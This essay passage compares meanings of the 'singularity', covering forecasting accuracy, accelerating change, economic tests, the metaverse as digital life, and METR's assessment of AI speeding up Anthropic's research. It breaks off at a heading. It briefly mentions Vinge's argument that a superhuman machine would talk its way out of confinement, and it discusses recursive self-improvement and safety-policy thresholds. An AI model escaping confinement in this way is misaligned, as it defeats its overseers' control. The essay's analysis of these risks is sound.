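Vinge described what the world would look like if he were wrong. Hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up", and what looked like a golden age would also be the end of progress. If he was right, he expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He thought ideas that once took decades to spread already took only about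 eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Computing power did not level off, and AI has reached high-level jobs. It is harder to say whether any machine has "woken up", because Vinge gave no test for it.

The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who could not guess any of its moves could still have bet on it to win. People can often predict what a capable agent will achieve without knowing how. Vinge himself made predictions of this kind, arguing that a superhuman machine would talk its way out of confinement and that competition between countries would defeat any ban on building one.

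A weaker claim, that forecasts should get worse as AI improves, is easier to test. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. The superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

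These are bad misses, but Todd's results look much more like bias than a sign that the future has become unpredictable. The average squared error of a set of forecasts is the square of their bias, which is their average error, plus their variance, which is how widely the errors scatter around that average. A forecaster who is always 20 points too low has a large bias and no variance, and can correct this by adding 20. If the future had become unpredictable, no such correction would help, because the errors would scatter unpredictably in both directions. The outcome also fell between what the AI experts and the company leaders had expected, so a forecast midway between the two would have been fairly accurate.

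One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared predictions for 2025 with the results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too low on others. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. For a set of cybersecurity problems, the forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. These errors are in the same direction as Todd's, so forecasters had a bias they could have noticed.

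Over the same few years, forecasters tended to underestimate what AI could do, while at least one well-placed person overestimated how fast the economy would respond. Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" for AI's disruption of business. He had expected it to come quickly after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but people went on buying from the same companies. Forecasters therefore need separate corrections for AI's abilities and their effects, rather than raising every number.

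Whether the future is predictable also depends on who is forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that the best AI systems would score about 31 on a scale where the top professional forecasters score 36, and that they would match them in about six months. AI might be able to foresee a future that people cannot foresee unaided. People could check the AI's record on settled questions, as they do with human forecasters, but a good record before a great upheaval would not guarantee a good one after it.

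Vinge's limit on prediction would be real if careful forecasters who had corrected for past errors still did no better than chance on questions a year or two ahead, including questions about wars, prices and jobs as well as AI benchmarks. This has not happened. The evidence fits a pattern in which people foresaw developments but expected them to happen later than they did.

### Technology that keeps speeding up

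Kurzweil argues that each technology helps people build the next one faster, so progress grows exponentially in many fields at once. He made this case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In both, he expects human-level AI in 2029 and predicts that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines.

His confidence comes partly from his record. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that in 2010 he rated his own predictions 86% accurate, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

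Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Assuming that the rate of progress doubles every ten years gives a total fairly close to his, about 14,800 years. The rate is then twice the 2000 level in 2010, four times in 2020 and 1,024 times in 2100. It is about 11 times the 2000 level in 2035, 23 times in 2045 and 45 times in 2055. In each of those years, progress is twice as fast as a decade earlier, so the curve gives no reason to single out 2045.

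Kurzweil bases his date on a level of machine intelligence rather than the shape of the curve, which gives him an answer to Kevin Kelly's objection in The Technium to dates read off an exponential. In 2005 he chose 2045 as the year in which the new machine intelligence created would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. An exponential reaches that level on a definite date, so the date is meaningful, but the level is arbitrary and reaching it would not by itself change anything. A billion is about thirty doublings and a million about twenty, so if machine intelligence doubles every year, setting the level at a million would move the singularity to 2035.

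Kelly also argues that nobody can perceive a great transition while it is happening. He imagines a caveman pointing out to his friends that they are talking. Language must have changed everything, yet each generation would have found its own way of speaking normal. Kelly first published the essay about twenty years ago and has since reposted it with a note that people still mistake this continuous change for an approaching singularity. His argument fits language, which took a very long time to develop, but it fits faster changes less well, since people in the 1840s knew that railways were transforming their world.

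To confirm accelerating change, we would need to see progress keep speeding up in most fields for decades. Mathematics has clearly sped up in 2026, but medicine shows why other fields may not keep pace. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a trial rentosertib, a lung drug the company had created with generative AI. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the trial is to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. AI may have found the drug quickly, but patients must still be observed for a year. Altman acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how far AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data are scarce. Accelerating change therefore has good support as a description of computing and now of mathematics, but much weaker support as a law covering technology in general.

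### A singularity in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus wanted a version of the singularity that he could test with economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether rapid improvement in computing could push the economy past a boundary after which growth would accelerate sharply. He found that the answer depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs to production.

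Suppose computing accounts for 10% of spending and grows by 30% a year, while the other 90% of the economy grows by 2%. Total growth is then 4.8%, the average of the two rates weighted by their shares of spending. Later growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes cheaper. If it is above 1, a growing share of spending goes to computing as its price falls, whereas if it is below 1, people soon have all the computing they want and spend more of their money on haircuts, houses and other things that computing has not made cheaper.

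| Years from now | Growth if elasticity is 2 | Growth if elasticity is 1 | Growth if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Computing improves at the same 30% rate in all three columns. In the first, computing comes to dominate the economy and total growth rises towards 30%, which would be extremely fast but still finite. In the last, people spend so little on computing that it adds almost nothing to total growth. AI could therefore get much better every year without causing an economic singularity.

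The same reasoning applies to production. If machines can readily replace workers, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income as machines get cheaper, and output per worker should rise faster and faster. Nordhaus tested for these and related trends, such as a growing share of computers and software in the capital stock. Most of the results were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

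His data came from before the present AI boom. Axios reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The country has had many quarters this fast before, and one quarter is a poor guide to a trend. Part of the upward revision to this figure came from investment in building AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside later makes anybody more productive.

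Output per hour is a better test, because it should rise if AI is doing work that people used to do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s. At that rate output per hour takes 33 years to double, and there is no sign in the figure that growth is speeding up.

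The division of income looks more favourable to Nordhaus's hypothesis. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Some of the remainder goes to the self-employed and to taxes, so capital's share may not have risen by as much as employees' share fell, but the trend is in the direction Nordhaus's test requires. It would be much stronger evidence if productivity were also accelerating. Without that, the trend could just as well come from firms keeping more of the gains from ordinary growth.

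The figures do not support the claim that an economic singularity has begun, but they don't rule out a later one, since businesses may take years to reorganise around a new technology. At a conference early in 2026, Altman complained that AI's spread through the economy felt "surprisingly slow" (Fortune, 2026). Slow adoption explains why the figures are modest, and it could be one reason they stay modest.

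### Which singularity Altman means

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he said that we were now in the singularity. By December he was agreeing with people in San Francisco who believe that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, the December remark puts the singularity back in the future. The three remarks make more sense if he was using "singularity" in different ways.

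Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is about accelerating change. He writes of an exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is really "one smooth curve". Kelly's objection is nearly the same, but he concludes that there is no singularity, while Altman concludes that we are living through it. In Altman's account, people are amazed by each new ability, then get used to it and want the next. But if the curve is smooth, there is no event horizon, so the essay's opening claim that we are past one implies a sharper break than the rest of the essay describes. Altman also mentions AI's help with AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he distinguishes this from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

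In July he was closer to the threshold definition. He said that the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table" had come, and they had talked about superintelligent AI. ABC News explained the remark as referring to AI improving itself, but none of the words it quotes from him mention that. The threshold reading also has a problem, because only a month earlier he was giving dates as late as 2030 for AI to pass human intelligence.

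Altman's December remarks are mostly about prediction. In the translation published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he says that people in 2000 could foresee 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could roughly make out 2025, but that he cannot now say with any confidence what will happen in 2029. This shrinking horizon is an almost measurable version of Vinge's idea. But in his own essay, Altman asked readers to remember how crazy the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020, which contradicts his claim that people could roughly make out 2025 by then. If 2025 was that hard to imagine in 2020, the horizon may not have shrunk as much as he feels it has.

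Altman now wants governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", in the words Sanders quotes. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such limit. Altman also describes starting "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a choice still to be made, and says he is not very confident that it would go well. So on the recursive-improvement definition, he does not think the singularity has fully begun.

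He is clearly not using Nordhaus's definition, because he expects AI to lower prices so much that "GDP may go down" while people live far better. Economists would reply that real GDP is adjusted for falling prices, so it should still rise if people buy more goods and services. But real GDP could miss benefits that are free, and if most of AI's benefits were free, Nordhaus's tests might not detect a change that everybody could feel.

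Accelerating change is still the best single description of what Altman means, since it is the only one of these ideas he has set out at length. It also fits his expectation that family life, games and swimming in lakes will go on much as before. He writes that many people will choose to live in much the same way, but that once brain-computer interfaces are good enough, "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'".

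## The singularity as life moving into virtual environments

Altman expects only some people to plug in, and his account doesn't depend on how many do. But on the digital-life definition, the singularity arrives when enough people live enough of their lives in virtual environments. The economist Edward Castronova published a book about online games in 2005. The publisher's page for it, Chicago Reference's *Synthetic Worlds*, includes the question of whether a day will come when "we spend more time in these synthetic worlds than in our own". The entrepreneur and podcaster Shaan Puri compared this idea with the singularity in 2021.

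### Puri's thread

Facebook renamed itself Meta on 28 October 2021. Gorichanaz (2022) recounts in *Being at Home in the Metaverse?* that the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had spent the summer describing the metaverse as an "embodied internet" that people would be inside. The podcaster Shaan Puri replied the next day in a Twitter thread. Homegrown reprints the main posts in *Podcaster Shaan Puri's Thread On the Metaverse Is Altering Public Perception*.

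Puri proposed that the metaverse is a time, the moment when "our digital life is worth more to us than our physical life". He wrote that "everyone is wrong" about it, because most people imagine a virtual place like the world of the film *Ready Player One*, the games Minecraft and Roblox, or what Zuckerberg had demonstrated the day before. He compared the metaverse with the singularity, by which he meant the moment when AI passes human intelligence. This is the threshold definition of the singularity, not the one based on a machine that improves itself.

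Puri describes the move into virtual environments as a gradual change that had already been going on for twenty years, as work, money and friendships moved onto screens. He expects a company to complete it by selling smart glasses that people wear all day, which will raise the share of our attention that goes to screens from 50% to 90% or more. Although the change is gradual, he says of reaching that level, "that's the moment in time when the metaverse starts".

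This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone liking headsets. If people already work, find partners and build reputations through flat screens, better hardware only speeds up something they have chosen for other reasons. Bove (2022), in *What is the Metaverse?*, paired the thread, which went viral again on Instagram in January 2022, with a Harris Poll of people aged 18 to 25. About 60% thought it more important to present oneself well online than in person. But only 44% felt more comfortable doing so online, and the poll was conducted for Squarespace, which sells website-building tools.

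Puri's figures fit his definition badly. If half our attention is on screens, digital life needs only a little more to take the larger share, and he doesn't explain why the threshold should be 90%. He also treats attention as a measure of worth ("where attention goes, energy flows"), although drivers give most of their attention to traffic without valuing it. The glasses also make attention harder to interpret. A person who cooks dinner while wearing them is looking at the pan through a screen, and if that counts as attention to a screen, the share could reach 90% without anyone changing what they do. Puri thinks the change is neither good nor bad.

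### Zuckerberg's answer and Chen's version

In the transcript of *Mark Zuckerberg*, an early 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asks Zuckerberg when there will be a "singularity moment for the metaverse". He means a time when most people have many or most of their meaningful experiences there, and he observes that people are already falling in love and making friends on two-dimensional screens. Zuckerberg says he has read a piece that defines the metaverse as a time when "immersive digital worlds become the primary way that we live our lives", and he calls this definition "a reasonable construct". He doesn't name the piece, but the idea is very close to Puri's.

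Zuckerberg thought he and Fridman probably already lived a very large part of their lives in digital worlds, through video meetings, email and WhatsApp. Immersion would continue this and add what he calls presence, the feeling of being in a place with other people. He expected many of the building blocks to exist within about ten years, and people to be working in virtual reality within five.

A few minutes later Zuckerberg made a much smaller claim. He said people would spend most of their "computing time" in virtual reality once it did the same things better, and that the goal was not to have them spend a lot more time with computers. Suppose someone is awake for 16 hours and uses a computer for seven of them. If four of those seven hours move into a headset, virtual reality takes up 57% of her computing time and 25% of her waking life. That would meet Zuckerberg's later standard but fall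 far short of the one he had just called reasonable.

The press reported the larger claim, and Al-Sibai, in *Mark Zuckerberg Gives Galaxy-Brained Explanation of Metaverse's Impending Singularity*, wondered whether Zuckerberg was telling us to give up on reality. Louis Rosenberg, who has worked on augmented reality for thirty years, also expects the metaverse to become a bigger part of our lives than the outside world, but thinks "it will not be good for humanity", according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg says it's 'reasonable' that the metaverse isn't a place* (2022).

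Phil Chen, an investor and the Chief Decentralized Officer of the headset maker HTC, makes the same comparison with AI but defines the metaverse by how people value assets. In Citi's *Understanding the Metaverse*, he describes it as the point at which "people value digital assets more than physical assets". Chen connects this with Web3, a plan for an internet in which people own their digital property instead of holding it only as long as a large platform allows.

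### Time, value and assets

Puri, Zuckerberg and Chen all say "a time, not a place", which makes them seem to agree, but they would look for that time in different data.

| Measure | Who uses it | What to record | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | Zuckerberg, and Puri in his figures for attention | Waking hours in virtual environments, from diaries or device logs | More than half for Zuckerberg, 90% or more for Puri |
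| Share of value | Puri in his definition, and Fridman in his question | The payment people would demand to give up the online or the in-person part of their work, friendships and leisure for a month | They demand more for the online part |
| Share of assets | Chen | The market value of what households own | Digital property is worth more than physical property |

The time measure depends on what counts as a virtual environment. Many office workers pass the halfway mark during the workday if any time online counts, but hardly anyone is close if only immersion counts. Zuckerberg used the broader definition when he said the change had begun, and the narrower one when he described what would complete it.

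Value is harder to measure. Nobody can give up physical life and keep the digital one, so asking people to choose between the two entire lives would not show which they value more. The test in the table is therefore limited to a month, and to parts of life that exist in both forms. It draws on Castronova's *On Virtual Economies* (2003), which treats willingness to pay, and to sacrifice time and effort, as the final measure of economic value. Castronova says that if people will pay $100,000 for a magic sword that exists only in a game, economists should accept that it is worth that much.

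Whether a household has crossed Chen's threshold for assets depends on what counts as "digital". If shares and bank balances count because they exist as electronic records, many well-off households crossed it years ago. If only cryptocurrencies, game items and other things with no physical counterpart count, a family with a house and a car is still far from it.

The measures can easily disagree about the same person. In BBC News' *'Exodus' to virtual worlds predicted* (2007), Castronova describes a father of two who spends 90 hours a week in a virtual world because he dislikes his wife, and a girl from a small town who goes online to make friends because her neighbours victimise her for her weight. The father has moved about 80% of his waking hours and might be glad to be stopped. The girl may spend only ten hours a week online but value them above everything else she does. Neither needs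 to own digital property worth selling, whereas a retired investor who has a fortune in bitcoin and goes online twice a week to check the price passes only Chen's test.

### Ball's network of worlds

Matthew Ball, an investor who published a book on the metaverse in 2022, holds the view that Puri was attacking. In Conversations with Tyler's *Matthew Ball on the Metaverse and Gaming* (2022), he describes a "massively scaled and interoperable network of 3D-rendered, real-time virtual worlds". The worlds persist when a user leaves, and an effectively unlimited number of people can be in them at once, each with a sense of being present. Ball is describing infrastructure. Engineers could finish it while the average person visited for twenty minutes a day, and Puri's moment could come through phones and email without it.

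Ball calls it a misconception that everything we do will shift to 3D. He expects people to keep typing on flat screens, much as they kept their personal computers after they bought smartphones. He also thinks headsets are unnecessary, since hundreds of millions of people a day already move through virtual spaces with a keyboard or touch screen. Asked when a typical suburban voter would say she was in the metaverse, as she would now say she has email, he said it was more than fifteen years away, which means after 2037. But this forecast is about access, and she could have access while still spending nearly all her time, money and affection outside the metaverse.

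### Castronova's migration

Castronova made an argument for this shift long before companies planned to build a metaverse. In a 2001 survey, about a third of the adult players of the online game EverQuest said they spent more hours in the game in a typical week than in paid work. His *Exodus to the Virtual World* (2007) treats such people as emigrants comparing two places to live, one of which is professionally designed to be enjoyable. "Would you rather be a Starbucks worker or a starship captain?" he asked the BBC. In a well-made game, everyone has something useful to do, the tasks are hard enough to be interesting, and effort brings a visible reward, while many jobs offer none of this.

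Castronova compared the exodus to virtual worlds with the departure of thousands of people from Britain for North America in the 1600s, which changed Britain as well as America. Some migrants would be colonists who don't come back, and others would only visit distant relatives. Those who stayed behind would demand a more enjoyable reality, and governments would have to compete. He complained that policy makers pursue growth although it "does not alleviate isolation, depression, frustration, or rage" (quoted in Rikomatic, 2007, *Castronova's Exodus to the Virtual World*).

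This is a better argument than Puri's because it gives people a reason to move and allows the physical world to respond. If employers made dull jobs more like good games, fewer people would leave. The argument's weak point is its idea of fun. Katherine Schmidt, in her National Catholic Reporter review *Exodus to the Virtual World* (2022), objects that Castronova means the kind that taps our instincts for survival, and that he hardly considers whether fleeting fun conflicts with happiness. She also finds it hard to picture a serious religious tradition in his future. People accept many things that aren't fun, such as caring for small children, for reasons that game designers don't have to consider.

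Castronova also told the BBC that everyone would be involved in a virtual environment within ten years. Game Developer's *GCG Book Review* describes the book's forecast as conceivably billions of people by about 2017. Billions of people were on social networks by then, but far fewer were spending their days in game worlds, so the forecast held up well only if social networks count as virtual environments.

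Castronova has since withdrawn part of his prediction. In 2001 he expected a single virtual world in which a person would read email, hold meetings and play games as one ideal self. "That is not what happened," he says in Beatrice Institute's *Episode 52 Transcript*. Rival companies split the large worlds up and sold each activity separately. One kind of battle from World of Warcraft, for example, became its own game, League of Legends. He calls this "the reverse of the metaverse". It counts against Ball's connected network much more than against Puri, since people can still spend twelve hours a day across separate apps. Castronova still expects the interviewer's future grandson to spend a great deal of his life looking at screens.

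### Whether virtual life is worth having

Castronova, an economist, accepts what people are willing to pay as the measure of value. A philosopher can still ask whether they are paying for an illusion. If they are, Puri's moment would be a mass mistake about what is worth having. David Chalmers, who also reconstructed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, gives the most careful defence of virtual life in *Reality+* (2022), where he argues that virtual reality is genuine reality. On his view, a virtual object is a pattern of data inside a computer, which really exists and affects the people who deal with it. A virtual chair isn't a wooden chair, but people in a virtual room can have real conversations and break real promises.

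The usual objection comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment in which a device gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many readers feel that they would be missing something, because they would only seem to write a great novel or make a friend. Chalmers replies that the machine's experiences follow a program, whereas people in a shared virtual world make their own choices and meet others who do the same, so someone who writes a novel there has actually written one. He concludes that life in a virtual world can in principle be about as meaningful as life outside one.

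Chalmers's argument that virtual life can be good removes an objection to the value measure, but it doesn't show that anyone will cross Puri's threshold, which requires virtual life to be worth more than the physical life people already have. Chalmers grants that current virtual worlds lack much of what a body provides. His argument also applies much better to a shared virtual world than to an evening spent watching videos alone, though both count equally toward hours spent in virtual environments.

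### A loop or a trend that levels off

Those who expect the shift say that work, friends, status and spending are moving online. Each can make the next move easier. Zuckerberg said that if virtual workstations made Meta's engineers 5% more productive, he would buy one for every engineer. Once colleagues meet as avatars, it makes sense to spend money on the avatars' clothes, and he expects clothes that work on many platforms to be worth more, so people will buy more of them. People also go where their friends and family are. Ball's parents joined Facebook to look at their children's lives, and he expects grandparents to reach the metaverse the same way. Castronova, in *Exodus*, adds that people who socialise mainly online care more about their profiles than about their cars. Digital Native's *Reality Privilege and Living Your Life Online* gives a reason why some would go sooner than others.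 Few people have the chance to live in Manhattan or visit the Pyramids, and online life has the most to offer people whose physical surroundings are limited.

Castronova's 2003 paper contains a model that can show where such a process would end. A person divides T hours between a game (H), paid work (L) and other leisure, and chooses the division that maximises

S · ln(H) + γ · ln(wL − pH) + δ · ln(T − H − L)

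S is how satisfying the game is, w is the hourly wage and p is the hourly price of playing. The second term is the money left for everything else, and the third is the remaining free time. γ and δ measure how much the person cares about each. The logarithms make each extra hour worth a little less than the one before, to reflect that people get bored.

This problem has a simple solution, although Castronova wrote that it does not. If the game is free, H = T · S/(S + γ + δ), so the game's share of the day equals its share of the total appeal. With 16 waking hours, S at 1, and γ and δ adding up to 7, the person plays for two hours. The game would have to become seven times as satisfying for the person to play for eight hours, and then doubling its appeal would add only another 2 hours and 40 minutes.

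The wage does not appear in the solution to Castronova's equation, although he expected the worst paid and the very best paid to play most. People who earn little give up less by playing, but they also need the money more, and the two effects cancel. The barista's choice is easier to explain if economists treat work as one more game, as the same paper suggests. Pay is then one of the game's rewards, and people leave a dull, badly paid job for a better game.

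The model so far has no feedback loop. Castronova points out that a virtual world is more valuable to each person if everyone they know is in it. Letting S rise with the share of the day that other people spend there adds this effect. In the table, everybody starts at two hours and then adjusts to what the others did in the previous round. If everyone else were there all day, S would rise from 1 to 8 with a moderate network effect and to 15 with a strong one. These numbers are illustrative.

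| Round | Hours a day, no network effect | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| In the end | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The feedback is real, and in the last column it raises the online share above half of people's waking hours. Each round adds less than the one before, because every hour that moves online makes the remaining physical hours scarcer and harder to give up. The process could be more abrupt if people moved only once most of their friends had, as happens when a whole office changes its messaging app in a week. Even then, the online share could not exceed 100%, so the digital-life loop can produce at most an S-curve, while the recursive-improvement loop has no ceiling so close.

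Other forces could stop it sooner. Castronova notes that crowds spoil a virtual world (ten thousand people can't enjoy hunting the same monster) and that adding content takes a lot of labour. AI may reduce that labour. Zuckerberg described a program that adds trees or a picnic to a virtual scene when the user asks for them. More fundamentally, people may not want immersion at all. Every describes sceptics who would not bet on most people often choosing virtual reality over an ordinary screen, even with a weightless headset and unlimited battery life. If they are right, the narrow version of the shift will level off very early, however far the broad version goes.

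### Whose life has to cross, and who would notice

Average time online can pass half of waking hours before most people reach that point. Suppose ten people are each awake for 16 hours a day, and six of them spend six hours online while four spend twelve. The average is 8.4 hours, which is more than half, although most of the group spends less than half. Fridman asked about a majority of the population, which is a stricter test here and a better one, because a few heavy users can't meet it for everyone else. Gorichanaz thinks the digital world has already taken precedence for "some of us", which could be true for a very long time without becoming true of most people.

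Puri gives no date beyond "soon", so his forecast could be confirmed but not disproved. Al-Sibai reports a more testable prediction from Melanie Subin, a director at the consulting firm Future Today Institute, that by 2030 a large proportion of people will be in the metaverse and many of them will spend most of their waking hours "jacked in". Time-use diaries could test this in 2030 if researchers first agree on whether using a phone counts as being in the metaverse.

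A more radical objection is that there is no line between online and offline life to cross. Vili Lehdonvirta, who studies virtual economies, warns researchers that describing online games as separate worlds is evocative but inaccurate, because players' lives run through both. In Fortune (2026), the technology investor Erik Torenberg likewise calls the division between online and offline an illusion. He points out that currency, religion and even horses also came between people and the world, and says that the internet differs in its scale and in how closely it is tailored to each user. If everything that mediates experience counts as virtual, the threshold is useless, because people would have crossed it in prehistory when they began using language. But a blurred boundary doesn't make every hour ambiguous, and time-use surveys already handle overlapping activities, such as cooking during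 a video call, by asking people for a main activity and a secondary one.

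## Is AI speeding up AI research?

People can already check the claim in the recursive-improvement definition that AI systems improve AI. If it is true, the companies with the best systems should be making better ones faster than they used to. Two measurements are relevant. Uplift is how much more a person gets done with AI tools than without them, and AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. A company could have a large uplift and hardly any acceleration, for example if its researchers wrote code four times as fast but waited just as long for chips to run it on.

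### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

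METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thinks the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This claim covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

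The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, a negligible speedup, to 2.9, an extraordinary one, so the choice of analysis matters more than the confidence interval suggests.

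When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, in which case some of the later rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its progress look smaller beside theirs.

The choice of reference period may also inflate the result. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. METR's reference period began six months before reasoning models appeared. Suppose a company improved by 6 points a year until September 2024 and by 14 points a year ever since. Its average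 over METR's reference period would be about 11.5 points a year, so it would seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.2 after October 2025, even though its pace had not changed since September 2024. METR lists an unusually slow reference period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

This doesn't fully explain a 1.9-fold increase, but it shows that the pace of progress on the index more than doubled once before, when people developed a better kind of model. A faster pace alone therefore cannot prove that AI is doing the research.

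Including the latest of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They are the best evidence against a one-off jump, but outsiders cannot test them.

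### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to exclude information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

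Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its compute between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion. It said that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the 1.9 is wrong, but each fact is a reason for a second group to repeat the work.

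Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower. Its Risk Report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "About two" would have been a fairer summary, since nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

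Anthropic was also becoming less sure of its assessment. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

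### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably mattered when the pace first picked up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cites no decisive evidence on the cause.

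Even if both of METR's central figures are right, AI has not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.18. In that case, AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9/1.18). The table applies the same calculation to other values.

| Total acceleration | AI caused half the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
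|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

AI's own contribution is above 1 throughout the table but reaches 2 only with the highest estimate of the total. The public evidence seems to best support a contribution of 1.3 to 1.6.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI. Anthropic said in its public offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted material. Her conclusion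 is plausible, but METR's figures don't establish it. METR compared the recent pace with a nineteen-month average, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which is at least as high as the average and probably higher.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

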